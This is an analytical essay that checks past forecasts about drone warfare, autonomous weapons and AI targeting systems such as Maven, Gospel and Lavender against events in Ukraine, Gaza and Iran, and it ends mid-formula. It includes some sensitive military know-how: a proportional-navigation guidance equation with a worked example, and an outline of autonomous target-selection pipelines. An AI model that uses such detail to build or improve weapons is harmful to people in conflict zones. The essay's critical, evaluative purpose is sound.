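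Hammes did better on drones that hunt other drones. He described a 2017 contest, sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which teams from American military academies flew swarms of 25 drones against each other, and he noted that nobody had tried to put the idea into service. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council. Just Security puts the price of one model, the Sting, at about $2,500, compared with more than $3 million for an American Patriot missile. The price gap overstates the Sting's advantage, because a Patriot can also stop ballistic missiles and a Sting cannot. Supply may matter as much as price. Ukraine used about 700 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in four winter months, while the manufacturer had made about 600 in the whole previous year.

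O'Hanlon's forecast that people would build defences against drones, but that some drones would still get through, has held up. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's finding that about one in ten of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reaches its target, and that an attack on a well-defended target may take more than 100 drones along one route. Hammes's stronger claim, that numbers alone "will overwhelm any current antiair system", has held up only in part. If nine in ten drones fail, each one that gets through costs as much as ten, which none of the forecasters' price comparisons allowed for. Expensive weapons can also fail often. According to Ukrainian military data in the same article, the success rate of American GMLRS guided rockets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023–2024, and often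 to about 8 per cent in 2025.

### Parked bombers, and the missing swarms

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins. Drivers parked near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out. One of the bases hit was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The security service said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten of those.

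Hammes and O'Hanlon had described this kind of attack quite closely. Small charges set off the fuel in large aircraft parked in the open, which matches the idea of "bringing the detonator". In 2016 Hammes recognised that cheap drones lacked range, and in 2020 he proposed packing them into standard shipping containers, which an enemy would find hard to identify. He had also written that drones generally favour the defender, but that large bases would be the exception. He overestimated the numbers needed, imagining hundreds or thousands of drones for each aircraft.

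O'Hanlon was right that small drones can destroy parked aircraft. It is too early to judge his forecast that *many* countries would be able to do this by 2038, although Israel also used drones it had smuggled into Iran when it attacked that country twelve days later.

Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones in the June attack had its own operator, so the attack was not a swarm. Russia has sent hundreds of drones at Ukrainian cities in a single night, but those raids were not swarms either if each drone followed a route programmed before launch and did not coordinate with the others.

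The swarm claim has held up in part, since there are a few cases of use in war. Israel said it used a drone swarm to find targets in Gaza in May 2021. By autumn 2025, some Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer that let a small group of drones, typically three, coordinate among themselves when each would strike. Neither case came close to the thousands of cooperating drones that Hammes imagined attacking ground forces in waves.

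The swarming forecast is software-driven, because swarming depends on what programs can do with the data the drones collect. The forecast of growing numbers is closer to sensor-driven, because the main result of that growth was a camera over almost every part of the front. In this case, the sensor-driven forecast came true sooner and on a much larger scale.

### Tanks, ships and aircraft

Whether drones have made large platforms obsolete depends on what "obsolete" means. Tanks in Ukraine probably can no longer do their old job in the old way, but armies still use them. The claim is too vague to score as Allen and Chan stated it, without a date, but narrower versions can be checked.

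The claim that drones make tanks obsolete has held up in part. Tanks have become scarce at the front. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance spotted 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front line between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. But Russia has since resumed using more armour in deliberate attacks, and each Ukrainian brigade still keeps a company of tanks. The best assault units use tanks and armoured carriers to bring infantry up to enemy positions.

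At sea, Ukraine used explosive drone boats and missiles to drive much of Russia's fleet away from its main Black Sea base, but missiles sank the largest ship Russia lost, the cruiser *Moskva*. The Houthis have sunk several merchant ships but no American warship. These cases suggest that hostile coasts have become more dangerous, but not dangerous enough to make warships obsolete.

Hammes's claim about crewed aircraft did not hold up. In 2025, the last year his chapter covered, Russian jets were dropping glide bombs on Ukrainian positions, and Israeli pilots bombed Iran for twelve days. Someone who reads "are rendering" as the start of a long process could still argue that it is too early to judge the claim.

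His comparison with trench warfare has held up better. Ukraine's drones systematically attack Russian forces in a belt about 30 kilometres deep. RBC-Ukraine credits the number of drones with ending Russian assaults by groups of 30 to 50 men, and Watling describes soldiers creeping forward under thermal sheeting in groups of two to five. But drones have also helped attackers, so this forecast, too, has held up in part. Azerbaijan used them in its successful offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported in August 2025 that Russian drones were systematically hitting Ukrainian supply routes to support advances.

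The share of losses caused by drones is hard to establish. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes over 60 per cent of Russian losses in 2025 to FPV drones. Unlike shells, FPV drones film their own attacks, so any count that relies on video will be biased towards drones. A filmed hit also does not always destroy the target. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drone strikes had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many of the damaged guns.

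Some analysts argue that artillery, mines and infantry still decide the ground war. Watling calls artillery fundamental to Ukrainian operations. A shell arrives quickly, carries more explosive than an FPV drone and works in bad weather and under heavy jamming. In the successful attacks he describes, drones lay mines to cut off a position, artillery collapses its defences, and infantry clear it with grenades and hold it. Two Ukrainian commanders who use these methods put their losses at 5 to 10 per cent in successful attacks, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed assaults without them. Two commanders are a small sample, however.

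These analysts also attribute the high share of drone kills partly to shortages, since Ukraine lacked soldiers and other weapons but could make its own drones. Senior officers in its drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, argues in Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* that Western armies should not copy Ukraine's dependence on drones.

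Shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia has had more men and has still expanded its FPV production by millions. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Watling considers constant observation of the battlefield the most transformative element of the war, and most of that observation comes from reconnaissance drones. Artillery crews now check for enemy drones overhead before they fire, and seldom fire more than ten rounds before taking cover.

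## Weapons that choose their own targets

In Ukraine a person still picks the target for nearly every attack drone. Several forecasts from 2015 to 2017 predicted that machines would take over that choice, and the best known put this at about now. On 25 August 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, described a "wholly robotic system" that would decide whether to kill. According to Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016), he said technologists had told the Pentagon that such a system was "a decade or so away". *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) presents this as an estimate for the whole world and adds that the US military had already decided not to fight that way.

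At the end of 2015 Defense Update reported that Russia aimed to make about 30 per cent of its combat power remote-controlled or robotic. Allen and Chan repeated the figure in 2017, and in one of their ten scenarios autonomous weapons made up most of the armed forces. Campaigners wanted a ban before that could happen. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for banning weapons that attack "without meaningful human control". In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges.

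Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worried more about accidents. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he warned that a single fault could make many of these weapons fail at once and even attack their own side.

### From launch to impact

When a small drone attacks a truck, the lowest layer of its software keeps it level by reading its motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusting the speed of each motor. Every FPV drone has this layer, and few people would call it AI.

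The drone then has to reach the right area. A pilot can steer it there, or software can follow a route by satellite navigation. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, a program can compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

Once the drone arrives, a neural network can draw boxes in each video frame around anything that resembles the objects in its training pictures. Each box has a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.82". The score reflects how much the object looks like a truck, not whether it belongs to the enemy.

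Somebody or something must now choose which box to attack. After that, a tracking program follows the chosen object from frame to frame and a guidance program steers towards it. One common steering rule is proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the drone's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which it closes on the target, ω is the rate at which the direction to the target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the drone will hit the target, so the drone accelerates sideways until the direction stops turning. With N at 3, a closing speed of 30 metres per second and a turning rate of 0.1 radians per second, the sideways acceleration is 9 metres per second squared, slightly less than the acceleration due to gravity.

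| Task | Piloted FPV drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay level | Software | Software | Software |
| Reach the area | Pilot | Usually the pilot | Software |
| Find possible targets | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes helped by software | Software |
| Choose one to attack | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Follow it and steer into it | Pilot | Software | Software |

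Terminal guidance covers only the last row. A program that waits for the pilot to tap a box may be otherwise identical to one that picks the highest-scoring box, and may run on the same chip. A tracker that loses sight of the truck it is following behind smoke and locks on to a similar one nearby has also, in effect, selected a target.

People who call a weapon "fully autonomous" do not always mean that it chooses its own targets. In CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military robots, describes plans to develop an experimental ground robot called Marker into a fully autonomous weapon. An operator would still designate the target, and the robot would work out how to reach it and which of its weapons to use.

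### Selva's decade

Autonomous weapons, as usually defined, existed before Selva spoke. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Selva seems to have had something more sophisticated in mind, because he excluded cruise missiles and mines that find their own way to a target after a person releases them. Yet he inconsistently described a robot that could decide whether to cause harm as already possible, according to the Pentagon's news report of the same talk, reproduced in European-Security's *DoD Studies ‘Terminator’ Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*: "It's not terribly refined, it's not terribly good, but it is here."

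The most famous evidence since then comes from Libya. In 2020, forces backed by the government in Tripoli pursued enemy fighters retreating under rocket fire. The report introduced by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons involved. News media around the world presented this as the first use of a "killer robot".

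The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack without a link to its operator, but it does not establish that the drone chose a person and killed him. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes the main passage, which attributes the attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The "or" leaves open which of them hit anyone. The panel also wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes what they could do, not what they did on a given day. It did not say whether anyone was hurt. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator has to approve each attack, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, concluded that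 it remained unclear whether the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously.

A stronger case is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, and published a list of its parts that included a small Nvidia computer built for image processing. The parts show that the drone can run a neural network, but not how often it picks a target without help or how often it picks the right one.

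Selva's forecast has held up in part. Machines that select and attack targets exist, and at least one has probably been used in combat. But crude versions already existed when he spoke, so the technologists were not describing something entirely new. No armed force has publicly demonstrated a weapon that can judge whether killing is justified, for example by recognizing that a soldier is trying to surrender.

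*Slaughterbots* is harder to judge because it told a story without giving a date. In his closing remarks, Russell said the film showed the result of combining and shrinking existing technologies. Phones can recognise faces and small drones can carry explosives, but there is no publicly documented case of a drone finding a person by face and killing them. Pilots in Ukraine do hunt individual soldiers with FPV drones, so part of the danger shown in the film has arrived without facial recognition software.

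### From the Lancet to guidance kits

In autumn 2023 Russia and Ukraine each announced a drone that could recognise targets and home in on them. Russia's was a version of the Lancet, and Ukraine's was the Saker Scout. *The revolution that wasn't*, an early 2024 article in the American trade publication Breaking Defense, found that neither drone seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months of trials at the front.

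The evidence on the Lancet came from its publicity videos, which had shown operators' screens with a moving box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that both had disappeared from the latest videos, and inferred that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Bendett and Alexander Kott, the former Army chief scientist who had graded the forecasts of the 1990s, found this plausible but could not confirm it. A video cannot show whether the software was steering the drone or only drawing a box for the operator.

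Breaking Defense also reported reasons to doubt that such drones would spread. A small drone has little room for a powerful computer, decoys fool recognition software even more easily than they fool people, and an expensive chip makes little sense on a drone that volunteers assemble at home. But Kott thought the software might be useful long before it was reliable, because an army fighting for survival will accept a 20 per cent improvement.

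The computer has since become much less of an obstacle. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Bondar (2026), a study of Russia's drone industry for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, analyses AI-enabling components that investigators recovered from Russian equipment. Finding such a component shows only that a weapon could run AI software.

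Kateryna Bondar also published the most widely quoted hit rates, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Manually controlled drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and software that flew the last stretch raised the rate to about 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than two.

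| Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 |
| 20 per cent | 5 |
| 70 per cent | 1.4 |
| 80 per cent | 1.3 |

At the midpoints, 15 and 75 per cent, guidance would be worth buying even if it made each drone almost five times as expensive. If that were true in ordinary fighting, almost every drone would probably have it by now. But Auterion's 33,000 kits would be enough for only about 1 per cent of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2025. Other companies make similar kits, so the real share was higher, but terminal guidance was still far from standard.

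The most likely explanation is that the figures come from favourable conditions. They are based on reports from Ukrainian units and developers, and nobody has published a trial that compared the two methods against the same targets under the same jamming. Watling's drone officer, who rated terminal guidance well below a pilot, was comparing it with a pilot who still has video. Software will look far better when compared with a pilot who has just lost video.

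### Did jamming force the change?

Hammes expected jamming to push armies towards autonomy, and Russian officials made the same argument during the war. In August 2024 the head of the defence ministry's AI directorate said developers were making remote-controlled systems autonomous because jamming had left them not effective enough. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that month that Russia's new ten-year defence plan had a section devoted to AI.

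Armies, however, also found alternatives to autonomy. They changed frequencies, bought more cheap drones than the enemy could stop, and controlled some of them through fibre-optic cable. They also found more pilots. Bondar describes private Russian drone schools that rewrite their courses as new equipment appears and pass operators' complaints straight to engineers. These schools eased the shortage of skilled pilots, which had been another argument for autonomy.

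Both sides of this argument are partly right because of how radio links work. Signal strength falls with the square of distance. If a pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power, mounted on the target, is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's. Hills and buildings also block the link as the drone descends. A pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few seconds, usually after he has seen and chosen the target.

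Jamming therefore created strong demand for terminal guidance but much weaker demand for software that selects targets. The exception is drones such as the V2U that hunt moving targets far behind the front, where a pilot may have no link at all. The prediction that jamming would force autonomy has partly held up, much more for steering than for choosing targets.

### Russia's 30 per cent

Sources disagree about when Russia meant to reach its target, but the evidence for 2025 is clearly better than the evidence for 2030. Allen and Chan gave 2030 and cited two articles. The Defense Update report, which they dated 31 December 2015, puts the goal "ten years from now", or 2025. The other article, The National Interest's *Get Ready, NATO*, contains neither the percentage nor the year. The Congressional Research Service also gives 2025, and Bendett told the CNAS audience that the defence ministry's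 classified 2014 robotics programme ran to 2025.

The later date may come from a mix-up with an American forecast. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that the American armed forces expected robots to make up 30 per cent of their combat vehicles by 2030.

Remote-controlled machines counted towards the target, so it was not mainly a target for autonomous weapons. Bendett wrote in The National Interest in 2017 that almost all Russian ground robots needed a remote operator. Nadibaidze also found that Russia was better at remote control and automation than at machine learning.

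The Uran-9, the most prominent of these robots, is a tracked vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, which a crew controls from another vehicle. After Russia tested it in Syria in 2018, Russian military researchers reported that operators repeatedly lost contact with it, that its control range among buildings fell to a few hundred metres, and that it could not shoot accurately while moving. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) adds that Russia made no significant use of combat or supply robots on the ground in Syria, although its forces had been there since 2015. The ministry nevertheless announced that it would take the Uran-9 into service.

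Ground robots did spread later, but from a very low base. TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025) quotes the defence minister as saying the army received several hundred in 2024. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* reports that more than 20 manufacturers were producing hundreds a year in 2026, in an industry that barely existed in 2022. An army with 5,000 crewed armoured vehicles would need more than 2,100 robots of comparable value to make up 30 per cent of the total. If the target meant ground vehicles, Russia missed it by a wide margin.

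If "combat power" meant the damage that weapons do, Russia may have passed the forecast level. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* cites Ukrainian commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi, who attributes up to 70 per cent of equipment losses in the war to drones. Because "combat power" can have either meaning, the claim as worded is too vague to score.

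### Fighter aircraft without pilots

According to the Congressional Research Service, Viktor Bondarev, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's upper house, said in November 2017 that AI would be able to replace "a pilot in an aircraft cockpit". The best evidence on that claim comes from the United States, where DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Programs from eight teams fought simulated duels between F-16 fighters, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none.

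The simulation suited the program, which received its opponent's exact position. A real aircraft would have to work that out from its sensors. The only weapon was a gun, and the program could use head-on attacks that training rules forbid human pilots to make because of the risk of collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in it during similar manoeuvres and said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to fire.

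Later tests moved beyond dogfights. In mid-2025, software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in long-range practice fights and signalled to the pilot when to shoot. Two uncrewed American prototypes designed to accompany crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after people aboard another aircraft authorised the shot.

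Software can thus do much of a fighter pilot's flying, and Bondarev's claim has partly held up as a statement about capability. None of these tests shows how well a program would tell friend from enemy in a crowded sky while the other side jammed its radar.

### How far autonomy has spread

The table gives each claim separate verdicts on capability, use in war and scale.

| Claim | Capability | Use in war | Scale |
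|---|---|---|---|
| Selva: a robot that decides whether to kill, by about 2026 | Held up in part | No claim | No claim |
| Russia: 30 per cent of combat power remote-controlled or robotic, by 2025 | Held up | Held up | Too vague to score |
| Bondarev: AI can replace a pilot in the cockpit, no date | Held up in part | No claim | No claim |
| Allen and Chan: autonomous weapons as the bulk of armed forces, no date | Held up in part | Held up in part | Not yet due |

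Allen and Chan described a scenario, not a forecast, so the last row shows only how close the world has come to it. The biggest gap is in scale. The millions of drones used in Ukraine do little to narrow it, because people choose the targets for nearly all of them.

### What American policy required

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a human "in the loop". Allen and Chan wrote that US policy had this requirement, as many people believed in 2017. The directive's 2012 text calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release an autonomous weapon, without approving each attack.

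The directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. It exempted some categories, including supervised weapons that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Weapons that home in on a target an operator has selected counted as semi-autonomous and needed no special review, so terminal guidance was generally exempt. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgement.

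Allen and Chan were therefore wrong about the directive's text, though close to what senior officers were saying. In a January 2016 speech published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Selva said a human was always in the loop when the military used uncrewed vehicles. That August he said the United States would not build weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction". These statements described practice and intention, which a later administration could change without amending the directive.

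### Mass failure

Scharre's warning depends on the fact that copies of a program share its faults. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten mistakes. If they all come from one flaw that appears in 1 per cent of battles, all 1,000 weapons fail together in one battle out of a hundred and none fail in the rest, though the average is still ten. Testing can easily miss a flaw that rare, and an enemy who finds it can trigger it on purpose.

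Scharre's main historical example was the Patriot air-defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. People supervised the batteries, but they had little time to act and trusted the computer's output. Scharre argued that the damage from such an error depends largely on how much a weapon can destroy before a person notices and stops it.

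There is no public record of the kind of mass failure he described, but no army has fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers, so his forecast has not yet been tested. Terminal guidance carries less of this risk, since a faulty tracker usually wastes only one drone, in an attack that a person has already approved. The risk would grow if armies let the same software choose targets for thousands of drones at once.

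## AI in intelligence analysis and the choice of targets

Software that helps people choose targets has spread much further than weapons that select targets without human input. Forecasters in 2017 expected this, and some thought the software would change who wins wars.

Allen and Chan wrote that machine learning might let the United States photograph and analyse the Earth's entire surface every day. They also wrote that software that combined many kinds of intelligence could give a country an advantage like the one the Allies gained in the Second World War by reading German coded messages. In one of their ten scenarios, surveillance became so thorough that it ended guerrilla war, because fighters hiding among civilians could no longer organise without leaving traces that a computer could connect.

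The same year, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar". The American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to C4ISRNET (2017), the article's vignettes depict swarms of autonomous weapons finding an enemy's weak points and deciding what to do about them in real time. In another essay, Husain and Allen expected software to minimise human decisions in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war".

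The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017. Its first job was to automate part of the work of watching drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and its first programs had to recognise 38 kinds of object. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever reviewed the footage.

### From a camera to a proposed target

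Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, now handles much more than drone video. The CSIS account explains the system in unusual detail, but one of its two writers is Allen, of Allen and Chan, and the account relies heavily on documents and demonstrations from Palantir, which builds the system.

The system first gathers data, which can include drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Neural networks box and label possible targets in the video and images, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label.

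The system then places the object on a map with other sources' reports about the same spot. This step may save the most time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

When a user selects an object as a target, another program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

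A person can stop the process when checking the label, choosing the target or ordering the strike. Some of these checks are much more useful than others. Confirming that an object is a truck does not establish whose truck it is. The officer who orders the strike may know only what the screen shows, and the approval then adds little to the software's output. An independent check requires time and some information from outside the system.

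Language models, added to the system later, let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English. They can also search for patterns across thousands of detections or suggest what to do next. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender proposes people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Yuval Abraham's interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call.

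Gospel's output is better documented because Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, talked about it before the war. He told an Israeli newspaper that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of May 2021 a machine produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half. The 50 cannot include every kind of target, since Israel struck about 1,500 in eight days in 2012.

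Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to six officers whom Abraham interviewed for his April 2024 article, it rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. Signs that raised the rating included belonging to a messaging group with a known member and changing phones often. At its peak, the system had marked up to 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a few hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers use the list widely.

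One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not fighters or were only loosely connected to them.

An error rate of 10 per cent would in fact be a good result for this kind of search, because fighters are a small part of the population. The share of listed people who really are fighters is

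sF / (sF + eC)

where F is the number of fighters, C the number of civilians, s the share of fighters the system finds and e the share of civilians it lists by mistake. Suppose Gaza had 30,000 fighters and 2.2 million civilians, and the system found 90 per cent of the fighters. If it wrongly listed just 1 per cent of civilians, it would list 27,000 fighters and 22,000 civilians, so only 55 per cent of the names would be correct. To reach 90 per cent, it could wrongly list no more than about one civilian in 700. A commander who wants more names can lower the rating needed to get on the list, and each step down brings in a larger proportion of civilians. Abraham's sources said that commanders did move this threshold, so a check of a few hundred names at one setting says little about the list at another.

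The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a senior data scientist from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, had described a program that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members. His account makes the denial hard to accept as it stands, but it doesn't confirm the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent, which still depend on Abraham's sources.

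### Maven becomes standard equipment

Maven spread slowly at first and then very quickly. Google left the project in 2018, and Palantir became its main contractor. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users by May 2026. The Joint Staff, the regional commands and intelligence agencies use Maven, and NATO bought a version for its military headquarters in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a permanent part of its budget, and it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related network in the 2027 financial year.

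The best evidence that the system saves labour comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people choosing targets, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. However, the exercises had no real enemy trying to hide, and officers in 2003 had worse radios and computers.

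CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the same corps recognised a tank correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has improved since then, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published newer figures.

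### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Citing the *Washington Post*, India TV (2026) reported roughly 900 missiles in the first 12 hours and nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24. Some accounts report the first figure as 900 strikes, but a single target can take several missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a separate CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down, which agrees with this average.

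Maven was central to American planning of these strikes. It included Anthropic's language model Claude, although the company was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of use. According to the *Washington Post*, as summarised by The Decoder, the two together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The *Guardian*, also summarised there, reported that Palantir's system recommended weapons, taking account of stocks, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision, RTÉ reported. Tech Brew cites experts who think this human oversight is becoming a formality.

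On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack, and concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission reached a similar finding about a strike on a sports centre, which Central Command denies carrying out. The mission asked American officials for information and got no answer.

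AI's role in the Minab strike is still unclear. O'Connor reports that news organisations have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon began its own investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, but has not released the results. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

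Outdated intelligence can kill civilians even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for an arms agency and its databases still showed the embassy at an old address. A system like Maven can make such errors more dangerous by showing an old record on the same clean map as that morning's satellite picture, and by giving staff so many targets that nobody has time to check how old each record is. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that would help prevent them.

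### Did software set the pace?

Much of the coverage of the Iran war assumes that AI made the pace of the campaign possible. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* treats the campaign's scale and pace as new, since armies had been bringing AI into targeting for almost a decade. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor says "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir commented when it asked about the system's performance.

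The first day of a war is poor evidence for this, because planners can spend months preparing for it. On 21 March 2003, without anything like Maven, the American-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq and flew hundreds of bombing missions. The tenfold claim therefore makes sense only if it refers to how many new targets a staff can process in a day, not how many it can hit. Many of the targets in Iran were also easy to find because they were fixed sites such as factories. The White House count includes 1,450 targets connected with Iran's industrial base.

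Israel's wars in Gaza are a better comparison because the same army fought in the same territory several times. Abraham collected the totals in November 2023.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Kochavi said the machine was producing 100 targets a day in 2021, but Israel struck no more targets per day in the 2021 war than in the 2012 war. The daily rate of strikes roughly tripled in 2023. Gospel and Lavender may have improved by then, but Israel's aims and rules had also changed. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, far more than they could usually risk in earlier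 wars. Officers told Abraham that the army preferred to use unguided bombs on junior fighters because it did not want to waste expensive ones. Reuters reported that the United States kept supplying bombs, including at least 14,000 weighing 2,000 pounds each by June 2024.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, explains why a much faster program can have a modest effect. If software speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor of s, the whole job goes faster by

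1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

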